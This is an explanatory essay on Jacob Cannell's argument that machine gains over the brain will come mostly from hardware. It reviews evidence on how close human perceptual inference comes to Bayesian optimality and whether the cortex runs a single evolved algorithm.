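# Faster hardware or better algorithms than the brain's: which leads to human-level and superhuman AI?

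## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

A machine could match or surpass human intelligence in two broad ways. It could run methods no better than the brain's on faster, larger or cheaper hardware (the *hardware route*), or it could run better methods that get more out of the same hardware and data (the *algorithm route*). An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer or brain can carry out. Engineers pursue both routes together, but forecasters distinguish them because chips improve along trends that can be charted, up to physical limits, whereas a new algorithm can arrive without warning and run immediately on existing machines.

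In early 2011, Jacob Cannell argued for the hardware route on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He pointed out that electronics already works orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than neurons and will in time become much denser. He was less sure that anyone could greatly improve on the brain's method of drawing conclusions from evidence, because evolution may already have found the best method or one close to it.

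### Neurons, cortex and inference

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It adds up signals from other neurons and, when the total is high enough, sends a brief pulse, or spike, down its output fibre. A synapse is the junction where that fibre meets the next neuron, and its strength determines how much the spike affects that neuron. Much of learning consists of changes in these strengths. In his later essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell puts the human brain at about 80 billion neurons and 2 × 10^14 synapses, or a few thousand synapses per neuron.

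Some 20 billion of those neurons are in the neocortex, or cortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Seeing, hearing, planning and speaking all depend on it. The sheet has about six layers, each with its own mix of cell types and pattern of connections, and this layered circuit repeats with modest variations across the cortex. If the wiring is much the same everywhere, the procedure may be too, and the visual cortex may handle vision only because it receives input from the eyes. The *cortical algorithm* is this hypothesized common procedure, which cortical circuits use to learn and to infer causes from sensory data.

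Inferring causes from sensory data is a case of *statistical inference*, which means drawing conclusions about hidden facts from noisy or incomplete data. Suppose a driver at dusk sees a dark shape on the road. On this road one such shape in ten is an animal and the rest are litter. The shape seems to move. Animals seem to move 80% of the time, and litter, because of the wind, 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the shape is an animal:

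(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

An *ideal observer* is a mathematical model that makes the best possible decision given the noise in its data. Here it would arrive at 31%, then brake or drive on according to how bad each mistake would be. Nobody with the same information could do better on average, so psychologists use ideal observers as a standard for human performance. *Near-optimal* means close to the best achievable result under stated limits. The limits need stating every time because a driver with poor eyesight may make near-optimal use of a blurred image and still hit the animal.

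### Three kinds of speed

"Faster than the brain" can mean several things. *Component speed* is how many times per second one basic part, such as a neuron or a transistor, can change state. *Throughput* is the total work done per second by all the parts running in parallel. Engineers usually measure it in FLOP/s, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

Cannell's own figures in the 2011 thread show how far component speed and throughput can diverge. He described the brain as slow but extremely wide and the computer as narrow but extremely fast. He gave the brain roughly 10^15 synapses (his later figure is lower), each able to switch about 10^3 times per second, and the computer about 10^9 transistors, each switching about 10^9 times per second. The computer's components were therefore about a million times faster, but both systems had the same peak throughput of about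 10^18 switchings per second.

*Serial speed* is how quickly a system completes steps that must follow one another. A person can recognise a complex scene in between about 100 milliseconds and a second. *Brain Efficiency* notes that each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes between a dozen and a hundred stages. A chatbot faces a similar constraint, because it can choose each word only after it has chosen the previous one. Its transistors may switch a billion times per second, but it writes far fewer words per second because each word requires a long chain of operations and a lot of data movement. Adding more chips can let it serve more users at once without making any single answer arrive sooner.

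### The LessWrong exchange

The debate took place in the comments on a post titled "Theists are wrong; is theism?", which asked why readers who took seriously the idea that our universe is a simulation still called themselves atheists. Cannell argued there about computer chips, mainly with a commenter who mentioned teaching calculus.

Cannell had claimed that general-purpose processors, the chips that run ordinary software, waste a factor of perhaps 10,000 on the kind of algorithm a generally intelligent machine would need. His opponent asked how he could know this when so little was understood about such algorithms. Cannell replied that the details hardly matter, because every serious approach he had seen spends most of its computation multiplying large tables of numbers, with some simple step in between, and a circuit built only for that will beat a general-purpose chip. He added that exact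 arithmetic is also wasteful, since a digital chip may use tens of thousands of transistors or more to multiply two numbers exactly, when a network that deals in probabilities needs only a rough weighted sum.

The opponent objected that once engineers fix an algorithm in silicon, they can no longer improve it. Cannell answered that a fixed circuit can still learn. The cortex constantly changes its synapses, and one unchanging rule can describe how. He also thought the ideal hardware would look much more like a brain than a conventional computer, because brains evolved to solve these problems using little energy.

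That drew an objection, and the central claim emerged from Cannell's reply. The opponent wrote that it was not at all obvious that the brain is efficient at the problems AI researchers care about, only that it does better than anything else we know of. Cannell compared this to doubting that Usain Bolt is extremely good at running because he is merely better than every other known runner. He then distinguished hardware from algorithms. He wrote that we can obviously improve on the brain's hardware in some ways, but he called whether we will ever greatly improve on the cortex's statistical inference "much more of an open question". Evolution might have had enough time to solve that problem completely, he wrote, or at least to "reach some nearly global maxima", meaning a design close to the best possible one.

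The opponent thought this unlikely, since natural selection favors reproduction, not inference as such. Cannell narrowed the claim to the repeated layered circuit, which all mammals share in some form and which has a counterpart in birds. He excluded the human mind as a whole and the large-scale plan of the human brain, which is recent in evolutionary terms and where he expected more room for improvement.

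They also disagreed about whether that circuit is general. Cannell cited experiments in which a camera sends a rough image to electrodes on a person's tongue. In time, he said, the part of the cortex connected to the tongue begins to process vision. He also cited kittens raised in such tightly controlled surroundings that they could not see vertical lines as adults, which suggested to him that the cortex learns even to detect vertical lines. He further argued that genes cannot spell out the brain's contents in advance, because by his rough figures the brain holds about 10^15 units of information and the genome about 10^9. His opponent brought up people who cannot recognise faces from an early age, which looks like the failure of a part that is normally built in. Cannell attributed such cases to damage or a disorder in a higher visual region that ordinarily learns faces. A third commenter,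 who disagreed with nearly everything else Cannell had said in the thread, agreed with him on this.

The opponent also doubted that the extra speed would be very useful. Recognising faces in a fraction of the time a person takes is not impressive, on this view, and faster vision would do little for the most important work, such as devising new algorithms or finding new physics. Cannell thought this overlooked how general the cortical circuit is. The cortex that learns to see also learns quantum mechanics, poetry and game design, so hardware that speeds up the circuit speeds up all of them. An ordinary processor attached to it could handle tasks that brains do badly, such as factoring large numbers.

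### The argument as a list of premises

Cannell never set the argument out in order; its parts lie scattered over several comments. Put together, they run as follows.

1. The cortex runs one general-purpose inference algorithm.
2. That algorithm is the best possible, or near it.
3. Electronics is far faster than neural tissue and is still improving.
4. Algorithms run out of room for improvement before hardware does.

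*Conclusion:* the large gains of machines over the brain will come from hardware.

The list states the argument more firmly than Cannell did. Cannell described premise 2 as "quite possible", so the conclusion can be no more certain than that.

Premise 1 lets us apply evidence about one ability to the others. If the cortex had a special-purpose circuit for vision, we could learn nothing from excellent vision about how well people reason about physics or money. Neuroscientists have not agreed on this premise. Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012) examined whether the regular structure of the cortex implies a single algorithm, and they called the hypothesis controversial in their title, *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*. Cannell later defended a broader version in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, citing the success of deep learning as indirect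 support. Deep learning trains large artificial neural networks using simple, general learning rules on fast parallel chips.

Machines may still be far from inferring as well as the cortex does, but if premise 2 holds, better algorithms cannot take them much further than that. Premise 3 is that hardware has no such limit nearby.

Premise 4 is about what happens over time, and Cannell gave a reason for it from computer science. Computer scientists sort algorithms into complexity classes by how fast the work grows as the problem grows. For example, a naive method of alphabetizing a list compares every name with every other, so a million names need about 10^12 comparisons. A good method needs roughly the number of names multiplied by its logarithm, or about 2 × 10^7 comparisons, so a better idea alone cuts the work by a factor of 50,000. Nobody can repeat that gain, because mathematicians have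 proved that the work cannot grow more slowly for any method that compares names. A cleverer programmer might still make the sorting two or three times faster, but that gain is a constant factor, which means it stays the same however long the list becomes.

Cannell held that most complex real-world problems follow this pattern. Better algorithms may contribute most of the progress at first, but once a method is in the best complexity class, algorithms can improve it only by constant factors, and hardware improvements far outweigh those. He therefore expected future machines to consist mostly of wide parallel processors with much circuitry specialised for statistical inference. Engineers could still program them at the level of the network, so the same building blocks could imitate a human brain, another mammal's, or a mind quite unlike either. Chips that go furthest in this direction, by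 placing memory and computation together as synapses do, are now called *neuromorphic hardware*.

### Better than what, and optimal at what?

Disputes about this argument easily shift between three comparisons. The first, between today's AI algorithms and last year's, measures *algorithmic progress*, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. That progress can be rapid while machines are still far behind the brain, and it can continue after they have overtaken it. The second is between AI algorithms and the cortex, and a fair test would give both the same task, experience and computing power. The third, between the cortex and the theoretical best, compares a person or animal with an ideal observer and involves no AI system.

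Premise 2 is about how the cortex compares with the theoretical best. The disagreement over Usain Bolt was partly about which comparison was meant, since a runner can beat every known rival and still be well short of the fastest speed a body could reach. Premise 4 is a forecast about algorithmic progress. A finding that AI algorithms now need half the computation they needed a year ago is therefore directly relevant to premise 4 but barely relevant to premise 2.

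"Optimal" means something different for inference, learning and energy use. For the driver at dusk, optimal inference means calculating the answer of 31% from the odds without error. Optimal learning means discovering those odds, the one in ten and the 80%, from as few evenings on the road as possible. A learner that reaches a given level of skill with little experience has high *data efficiency*. Optimal energy use means doing the calculation with as few joules as possible. There is a physical limit on how few, because erasing one bit of information must turn at least kT ln 2 of energy into heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum, called the *Landauer limit*, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

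A system can be optimal in one of these ways without being optimal in the others. A brain might weigh the odds perfectly but take ten thousand evenings to learn them, and a computer might weigh and learn them equally well but use a thousand times the energy. In the 2011 thread, Cannell wrote mainly about inference and used energy to explain why the brain has the design it has.

He expanded the case in *Brain Efficiency*, which treats energy, space, speed, circuits and data as separate measures and sets aside how good people's learned methods of thought are. He concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts of power, the brain's available cooling and a lifetime of about 10 billion moments of experience. He has also kept his view of where the large gains lie, granting in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies* that a massive advance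 on the brain is possible, "but mostly just in terms of raw speed".

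## How close to optimal is human inference in experiments?

The most direct evidence for premise 2, that the cortical algorithm is the best possible or near it, comes from psychophysics, which measures how people's judgements depend on physical stimuli. People often perform very close to an ideal observer when they combine two simple signals. But with many signals or several possible answers, they fail to use much of the information from their senses, and researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw or a sensible way to save resources.

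### The parts of an ideal observer

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, build an ideal observer from four parts, which the driver at dusk can illustrate. The *likelihood* is the chance of getting a given observation in each possible state of the world: animals seem to move 80% of the time and litter 20%. The *prior* is the chance of each state before the observation: one shape in ten is an animal. The *cost function* gives the harm each action does in each state, and the *decision rule* turns the other three into an action. The optimal rule, after an observation x, is to choose the action a with the smallest value of

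Σ p(x | s) × p(s) × L(s, a)

where the sum runs over every state s, p(x | s) is the likelihood, p(s) the prior and L(s, a) the cost.

Suppose that hitting an animal is ten times as bad as braking for litter, and that correct choices do no harm. When the shape seems to move, driving on has a harm score of 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 and braking has a score of 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18, so the driver should brake even though the shape is probably litter. When it seems still, driving on has a score of 0.2 and braking 0.72, so the driver should carry on.

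Experimenters usually assume that a person's prior and loss function match the experiment's, and that Gaussian sensory noise is the only source of error. They count behaviour that doesn't fit these assumptions as suboptimal. But Rahnev and Denison mention that some people may avoid false alarms in a detection task more than the experimenter intended, because they see them as a kind of lie. These people look biased, but their decisions may be optimal under their own loss function.

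### Combining two cues

Much of the case for near-optimality rests on a task in which the best answer is a weighted average. Suppose someone looks at a ridge and feels it at the same time. Sight gives one estimate of its height and touch gives another. Each is right on average but has a random error, with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ₁ for sight and σ₂ for touch, and the two errors are independent. The person gives sight a weight of w and touch a weight of 1 − w. The variance of the combined estimate, which is its standard deviation squared, is then

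V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

The best w makes V as small as possible, which happens where the slope of V is zero:

2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² = 0, so w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

This amounts to weighting each cue in proportion to 1/σ², a measure of its reliability. Putting w back into the formula for V gives

V = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

If the errors follow a bell curve and every height was equally likely beforehand, the weighted average is the same estimate that Bayes' rule gives, so no other method could be more accurate.

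With σ₁ = 1 mm and σ₂ = 2 mm, the weights are 0.8 for sight and 0.2 for touch. If the estimate is 54 mm by sight and 59 mm by touch, the best combined estimate is 55 mm. Its variance is 0.8 mm², so its σ is about 0.89 mm, only 11% lower than for sight alone. A plain average of the two would have a σ of about 1.12 mm, which is worse than ignoring touch. Because the gain in precision is often this small, a good experiment also measures the weights.

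### Sight and touch

In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002), observers saw a virtual ridge through stereo glasses while two motorised devices pushed back against the thumb and index finger, so that the ridge also felt solid. On each trial, the observers judged which of two ridges was taller.

The experimenters first tested each sense alone. By touch, observers could reliably tell ridges apart when their heights differed by about 8.5% of the 55 mm average. By sight, they needed a difference of only 4%. The experimenters then added noise to the picture by randomly shifting its dots in depth, and at the highest noise level observers needed a difference of 20%. Given these thresholds, an ideal observer using both senses would give sight a weight of about 0.82 when the picture is clear and about 0.15 when it is noisiest.

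In the main experiment, the ridge's seen and felt heights sometimes differed by 3 or 6 mm, and observers were not told. The single height they judged equal to such a ridge showed how much weight they gave each sense. As the picture grew noisier, observers gave less weight to sight and more to touch, much as the formula predicts. Their precision when using both senses was also close to the prediction. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so observers must have set the weights within the one second that each ridge was present.

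This is strong evidence for near-optimal combination because Ernst and Banks derived their predictions from separate measurements and did not adjust them to fit the result. But the evidence is narrow, since they thank only four people for serving as observers, and sight and touch never disagreed by more than 11%. When the senses disagree strongly, averaging them is a mistake because the signals may come from two different objects. An ideal observer must then first estimate how likely the signals are to share a cause. Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026) review such experiments in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* and conclude that people approach optimal combination when the disagreement is small, and gradually stop combining the signals as it grows. A Bayesian model that compares the probabilities of one cause and two reproduces this pattern in tasks involving place, timing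 and self-motion.

### Movement and learned expectations

An ideal observer also needs the right prior. Körding and Wolpert's *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004) tested whether people can learn one. Ten people reached for a target without seeing their hand, while a cursor represented their finger. The computer shifted the cursor to the right by an amount that varied between trials, with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the reach, the cursor appeared for a tenth of a second, either clearly or as a small or large blurred cloud. On some trials it did not appear.

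The best estimate of the shift is again a weighted average, here of the learned 1 cm and the shift the person sees. The blurrier the cursor, the more weight the 1 cm should get. After 1,000 practice trials, people who saw no cursor aimed 0.97 cm to the left of the target, so they had learned the average shift almost exactly. People relied on this average more when the cursor was blurred than when it was clear. From the errors, Körding and Wolpert estimated that people's visual uncertainty was 0.36 cm with the clear cursor and 0.8 cm with the blurriest. By the formula, someone who sees a 2 cm shift should correct for about 1.66 cm with the clear cursor and 1.28 cm with the blurriest.

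Two simpler strategies did not fit the results. People who trusted the cursor completely would have shown no pull towards 1 cm, and people who had learned one fixed correction would have shown the same pull at every level of blur. In a second experiment, six new people faced shifts that clustered around two values 4 cm apart, and their responses implied that they had learned both clusters.

Körding and Wolpert claimed only a qualitative match with Bayes' rule. They had no separate measure of visual uncertainty, so they inferred it from the same responses that they were trying to explain. Duffy, Igan and colleagues cast doubt on even that match in *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2021, published in *Cortex* in 2022), which reanalysed the individual trials that the original analysis had averaged. They found that people responded less to the small, clear cursor than to the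 larger clouds, the opposite of the original finding. They also found that recent trials influenced people, and saw no sign that people had learned the whole distribution of shifts. They concluded that averaging had created the appearance of optimal learning. Experiments on sight and touch therefore support premise 2 much better than those on movement.

### How neurons could do the sums

If people do weight cues by reliability, their neurons must somehow carry out the calculation. The same stimulus makes a cortical neuron fire a different number of spikes each time. In *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes*, Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006) showed mathematically that this variability can make the calculation easy, even though it seems to make neurons poorly suited to it.

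Picture a row of neurons, each responding most strongly to a slightly different height. A ridge of 55 mm produces a hill of activity whose peak lies near the 55 mm neuron. In the cortex, the variance of a neuron's spike count grows in proportion to its average count. Under this kind of noise, a tall hill pins the height down precisely and a low hill leaves it vague, because the height of the hill is proportional to 1/σ². Now let a third row of neurons add up two such hills, neuron by neuron, one from sight and one from touch. The heights of the hills add, and therefore so do the values of 1/σ²:

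1/σ₃² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

This is the formula for optimal combination in another form. In the example with σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2, the hills' heights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so their sum is 5/4 as tall as the hill from sight alone, and the variance falls to 4/5 of its value for sight alone. No neuron has to calculate a weight, because the more reliable cue automatically contributes the taller hill.

Ma and colleagues extended the result to rows of neurons with quite different response patterns, which a third row can combine optimally by weighting its inputs. They also simulated a network of more realistic, spiking neurons, whose estimates stayed close to the optimum across a wide range of reliabilities. Jordan, Sacramento and colleagues (2024), in *Conductance-based dendrites perform Bayes-optimal cue integration*, argue that even a single neuron could combine cues optimally. In their model, each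 input branch of the cell supplies an estimate, and how easily current flows across the branch's membrane indicates how reliable that estimate is.

Both results come from theory and simulation. They show that combining a few cues near-optimally takes little more than addition, which makes it plausible that brain tissue could do it. Because that calculation is so simple, the results provide little evidence about problems in which the optimal calculation is hard.

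### Where people fall short

Rahnev and Denison reviewed the perception literature and found reports of suboptimal behaviour in nearly every kind of task. They sorted these reports into eight classes, including setting a poor threshold for saying yes, letting the threshold drift or failing to adjust it, trading speed against accuracy badly, misjudging one's own confidence and giving cues the wrong weights. They also count visual illusions and other perceptual biases as suboptimal.

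They also reanalysed a study in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern leaned clockwise or anticlockwise. The two were equally common, so an ideal observer with equally clear views of both would have had no preference. Yet in 57 of the 68 sessions people gave one answer significantly too often, and each person's preference tended to persist across days. The group looked nearly unbiased only because opposite preferences cancelled out, so averaging over people can make biased observers look optimal.

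But biases like these may reduce accuracy very little. Each session had 480 trials, enough to detect a person who says "clockwise" 55% of the time. If the noise is bell-shaped and the person would otherwise get 77% right, such a preference lowers the score by only about 0.3 percentage points. People can therefore be biased in 57 of 68 sessions and still be near-optimal in accuracy, so for premise 2 the size of the loss matters more than how often it occurs.

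Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, measured how far people fall short of optimal in a harder task. Thirty people looked at four tilted ellipses and said whether one of them was a target, which tended to lean clockwise while the others tended to lean anticlockwise. On average, the participants' sensitivity (the distance between the signals for "target" and "no target", relative to the noise) was 18.1% below optimal. In a simple two-choice task, a shortfall of this size would reduce a possible 85% correct to about 80%. Because sensitivity normally grows with the square root of the amount of evidence, the shortfall is also roughly equivalent to discarding a third of the evidence.

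Stengård and van den Berg found no sign that the gap depended on whether people saw the ellipses for 67 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, so poor eyesight does not explain it. The best-fitting model was an "imperfect Bayesian", an observer who applies Bayes' rule but makes errors in the calculation. It clearly outperformed both a flawless Bayesian and ten models based on shortcuts, so people had not replaced Bayes' rule with something cruder, such as responding to the average tilt.

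Their method also raises a problem for earlier claims of optimality. Many researchers adjust the amount of sensory noise in their model until it fits. If a person reasons badly, they can overestimate the noise to account for the mistakes, and the person then appears to make perfect use of poor information. Stengård and van den Berg limited how far their noise estimates could move to prevent this.

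Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, investigated where people's errors arise. People saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns, about three per second, and then judged which of two or three "decks" the patterns had come from. The errors could have arisen in seeing the patterns, in interpreting and adding up the evidence, or in choosing a response. Errors in choosing a response would not depend on the number of patterns, but the variability of people's choices grew steadily with that number. Errors in seeing could Explain the variability only if people were unable to distinguish tilts less than about 20 degrees apart, and a direct test put their limit at 2.4 degrees.

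Inference was therefore the main source of suboptimal choices. About two-thirds of this error was imprecision (variation with no consistent pattern), and the rest was systematic bias. The imprecision destroyed about 30% of the information in each card, close to the rough estimate of a third for the ellipses.

People lose even more when there are several possible answers. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, showed 32 people a grid of 49 coloured circles for half a second. One of four colours was the most common, with 16 circles against 11 for each of the others. People picked the right colour 69.2% of the time. In a separate condition, they had to choose between just two colours, the right one and one of the others, after the grid had vanished. They scored 78%. They should have scored 84.2% if they had remembered how common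 all four colours seemed, and 79.7% if they had remembered only the colour that seemed most common and guessed whenever it was not on offer.

A second experiment with six symbols gave a similar result. People scored 71.6%. The predicted score was 77.5% if they kept a full record and 70.1% if they kept a record of only the leading symbol. Their senses had collected information about the other symbols, but most of it wasn't used in the decision. Everyday perception usually involves more than two possibilities, so experiments with two answers probably overstate how close to optimal the brain is.

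### Perception and judgement

Psychologists who study perception tend to describe people as near-optimal, while those who study judgement tend to describe them as biased. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, reproduced both findings in one task. People judged the average tilt of eight striped patterns. The experimenters made the task harder either by making the patterns fainter, which adds noise to seeing them, or by making their tilts more varied, which adds noise to combining them. They set both changes to lower accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

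People seemed to allow for the noise in their vision but not for the noise in their own thinking. On some trials, a cue gave the right answer with 75% probability. People sensibly relied on the cue more when the patterns were faint. When the tilts varied, they relied on it less than in the easy condition, although they made as many mistakes as with faint patterns. They also overestimated their accuracy and were less willing to skip a difficult trial in return for a 75% chance of being marked correct.

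This affects how far premise 1 lets us generalize from the evidence. Even if one algorithm runs throughout the cortex, people who make excellent use of a blurred image may not make excellent use of conflicting facts. In this experiment, the same people did well on some stimuli and badly on others within minutes, though the stimuli differed only in what made them difficult.

*Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* (Liu, Holland and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on assumptions behind older tests. In the study, 15 people located lights and sounds over 3,000 trials each. Sensory noise was lowest straight ahead, rose to either side and then levelled off, whereas most earlier models assumed it was the same in every direction. People's expectations had a sharp central peak and broad tails, rather than the bell curve those models assumed. The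 lights were spread evenly across much of the display, so this peak was the wrong prior for the experiment, though it might suit ordinary life. The senses were also noisier when both were in use, whereas the standard formula assumes that each is as precise as it is alone. A Bayesian model still described people well, but only after the researchers had inferred its noise and prior from people's behaviour. Such a fit shows that people reason in a Bayesian way from their own assumptions, which is a weaker result than showing that they make the best possible use of the data.

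### Why hard problems force approximation

*Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) argues that the brain cannot be optimal on complex problems. Four of its five authors also wrote the 2006 paper on how neurons could combine cues optimally.

They use the example of a politician who hires two polling companies to show how a wrong calculation can look like noise. One company asks 900 people each week and the other asks 100, so the best estimate of the politician's approval gives the larger poll a weight of 0.9. A politician who doesn't know the sample sizes takes a plain average. If true approval is always 60%, the best estimate varies from week to week by about 1.5 percentage points and the plain average by about 2.6. The extra variation comes entirely from using the wrong weights, since the politician's arithmetic adds no randomness.

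Beck and colleagues think the brain often has to approximate optimal inference, for two reasons. First, the true likelihoods may be too complicated to know. To recognise cars optimally, a person would need to know how every possible car could look, even a convertible if they had never seen one. Second, even when the likelihoods are known, the calculation may take too long. A smell is a mixture of odours, and a mammal has about a thousand types of receptor to tell tens of thousands of odours apart. The time needed to identify exactly which odours are present grows exponentially with the number of odours that matter. Most interesting inference problems also take exponentially longer as they get larger. Beck and colleagues therefore expect people to be near-optimal at simple tasks, such as detecting a few photons in a dark room, and much further from optimal at recognising objects.

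The exponential growth affects computers too, so it shows that neither they nor the brain can be exact, but not that a machine could do much better than the brain. For hard problems, premise 2 therefore has to mean that the cortical algorithm is close to the best *approximation*, and no one knows how good that is. Exact inference provides a fixed standard for judging how well people combine sight and touch, but for object recognition, someone might always find a better approximation.

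### Does the cost of thinking excuse the errors?

Defenders of optimality reply that these experiments use the wrong standard. Thinking takes time and energy, so a brain should stop improving an answer when the expected gain no longer justifies using more of either. This view, called *resource rationality*, compares the brain with the best procedure it could run instead of the best possible decision. The best procedure is the one with the highest expected reward after subtracting the value of the time and energy it uses.

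Suppose a brain estimates something by averaging n noisy internal samples. The average loss from error is 1/n, and each sample adds a further loss of c. The total, 1/n + cn, is smallest when n = 1/√c. With c = 0.01, the brain should take 10 samples and accept a loss from error of 0.1. An observer with unlimited samples would make no error, but taking more than 10 would increase this brain's total loss. On this view, losing 30% of the information from each card, as people did, may be a reasonable way to save effort, and so may remembering only the most common colour in a grid.

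The reply is plausible, and some version of it must be true, since no brain has the resources for exact inference on hard problems. But it has two weaknesses as a defence of premise 2. First, researchers who can freely choose what resources a mental operation is assumed to use can make almost any error look optimal, just as they can by freely choosing the amount of sensory noise. To test the claim, they would have to measure those resources separately, predict the size of the error from them, and show that no other procedure within the brain's limits does better. Second, the reply has trouble explaining the noise-blindness experiment. People already knew how to rely on the cue when the patterns were faint, so doing the same when the tilts varied would seem to require few extra resources. A defender could answer that the resources go into tracking errors in one's own thinking, but would then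 need evidence for this.

The other weakness is that what counts as optimal depends on the resources a computation takes. If each sample takes 10,000 times fewer resources, the brain in the example should take 1,000 samples, and its loss from error falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The algorithm stays the same and the whole improvement comes from more efficient hardware, in line with Cannell's argument. But some errors don't shrink this way and require a better algorithm. Beck and colleagues simulated a network that gave too much weight to the less reliable of two cues, and found that adding neurons could not remove the resulting error. Likewise, the politician could commission both polls a million times and still weight them wrongly.

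Resource rationality would therefore support a weaker premise, that the cortical algorithm is about the best that neural tissue can run on its energy supply. Cannell makes a similar claim in *Brain Efficiency*, where he ties the brain's efficiency to its 10 watts and one lifetime of experience. The same algorithm might not be the best choice for a machine with a thousand times the power. Drugowitsch and colleagues found that imprecision outweighed bias by two to one, which gives some support to the hardware route, since a machine can be made precise. But their task had simple rules that people could learn, and wrong assumptions should matter more where the rules are harder to discover.

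### What the experiments measure

Even the best results here concern how people use signals that their senses have already produced. Ernst and Banks calculated the optimal way to combine sight and touch from how well each observer did with each sense alone. If an observer's visual cortex had discarded half the information in the picture, it would have done so both when sight was tested alone and when it was combined with touch. The calculated optimum would have reflected that loss, and the observer could still have matched it perfectly. "Near-optimal" in that study means near-optimal given the observer's own single-sense estimates. The study doesn't show whether a better algorithm could extract more from the light reaching the eye.

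The ideal observer for these tasks is also easy to build, since a computer can work out the best combination of two cues in a few arithmetic operations. When people match it, no algorithm can beat them by much on the same signals, which supports premise 2 within that small domain. The LessWrong post *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes by Wei Ji Ma et al* drew attention to the neural theory and noted that "near-optimal" there refers to integrating information, not to conscious reasoning.

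General learning is a different task from the ones in these experiments. The researcher decides what people must estimate, which signals bear on it and what counts as success, and often gives them hundreds of practice trials. Outside the laboratory, a learner has to discover which features of the world are worth estimating and how those features produce what it sees. A child does this when learning what cars are and later recognising the first convertible they see as a car. Psychologists cannot score the child against an ideal observer, because nobody can write down the likelihoods the observer would need.

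## Has evolution had time to perfect the cortical algorithm?

Nobody can build an ideal observer for general learning, so Cannell supported premise 2 by arguing that the cortical circuit is old enough for natural selection to have perfected it. The argument is strongest for the early stages of vision, where the cortex may well do about as much as neurons can. It is much weaker for reasoning, partly because it assumes that the whole cortex runs the same procedure, which neuroscientists dispute.

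### The argument from age

Cannell starts from the layered cortical circuit, which all mammals share and which must therefore be far older than human intelligence. The last common ancestor of living mammals lived well over 100 million years ago, whereas our species is a few hundred thousand years old. If one circuit learns vision, hearing and touch, selection for any of these senses would have favoured the same improvements to it. After so long under such broad selection, the circuit should have little room left for improvement.

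His opponent in the 2011 thread had pointed out that selection favours reproduction, and added that good immune systems and muscles mattered too. Much of the selection on human brains, the opponent said, was probably for coping with complicated societies. The opponent also thought most human skills were too recent for anyone to assume they are near a limit. People see well compared with other mammals, but no other animal does mathematics, so comparing people with other animals cannot show that people are good at it. About one in ten of the opponent's calculus students could not divide one fraction by another.

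Cannell called this a good point and fell back on his narrower claim, which covers the old circuit but not the newer arrangement of regions built from it. This preserves premise 2 but weakens the conclusion that machines' large gains will come from hardware. Even if the circuit is perfect, arranging copies of it better might bring large algorithmic gains, just as a better sorting method can on the same chip.

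### Does the whole cortex run one procedure?

The best-known evidence for a common procedure comes from rewiring experiments. Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes one from 2000, in which Sharma and colleagues redirected the visual pathways of ferrets into the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed detectors for edges at particular angles, like those in normal visual cortex, and it worked as visual cortex. Cannell grants that it worked less well than normal visual cortex, but suggests that crude surgery may be the reason. He also cites brain scans from 2011 of blind people who navigate by clicking and listening to the echoes. They process the echoes mainly in what would normally be visual cortex.

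These results show that cortex can take on unusual work, but something other than one general procedure might explain them. Stem cells start out alike and become skin or muscle because signals around them switch on different genetic programmes. Visual input might similarly switch on an inherited visual programme wherever in the cortex it arrives. Reading is better evidence for a general procedure, because writing is too recent for people to have evolved a programme for reading it. However, readers may be reusing a programme for recognising shapes.

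A further objection is that the same specialised regions appear in the same places in almost every human brain. Cannell answers that nerve fibres from the eyes and ears arrive at the same places in everyone, and that similar experience then produces similar regions.

Cortical anatomy is less uniform than it once seemed. Early studies of several cortical areas and species counted 80 to 120 neurons in a cylinder of cortex 30 micrometres wide. The main exception was the primary visual cortex (V1) of primates, which had about 270. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* (2022) reports that later work has not supported this uniformity. In monkeys, for example, one class of neuron has small, simple input branches in V1 and larger, more complex ones in visual areas further forward.

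Researchers also spent decades looking for a "cortical column", a self-contained block that performs the same computation everywhere. In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, Haueis and Margulies (2026) explain that the search has failed because columns lack clear boundaries, many responses do not follow a columnar pattern, and columns vary between species. A leading replacement is the "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between types of neuron, with no fixed edges. It is not yet known whether all mammals share it.

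Even that pattern may not describe the whole cortex. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, point out that it comes from V1, which may be the most extreme area, with very dense cells and sharply distinct layers. Most other areas have fewer cells and less distinct layers, and Beul and Hilgetag think it unlikely that the connections stay the same when the structure varies so much.

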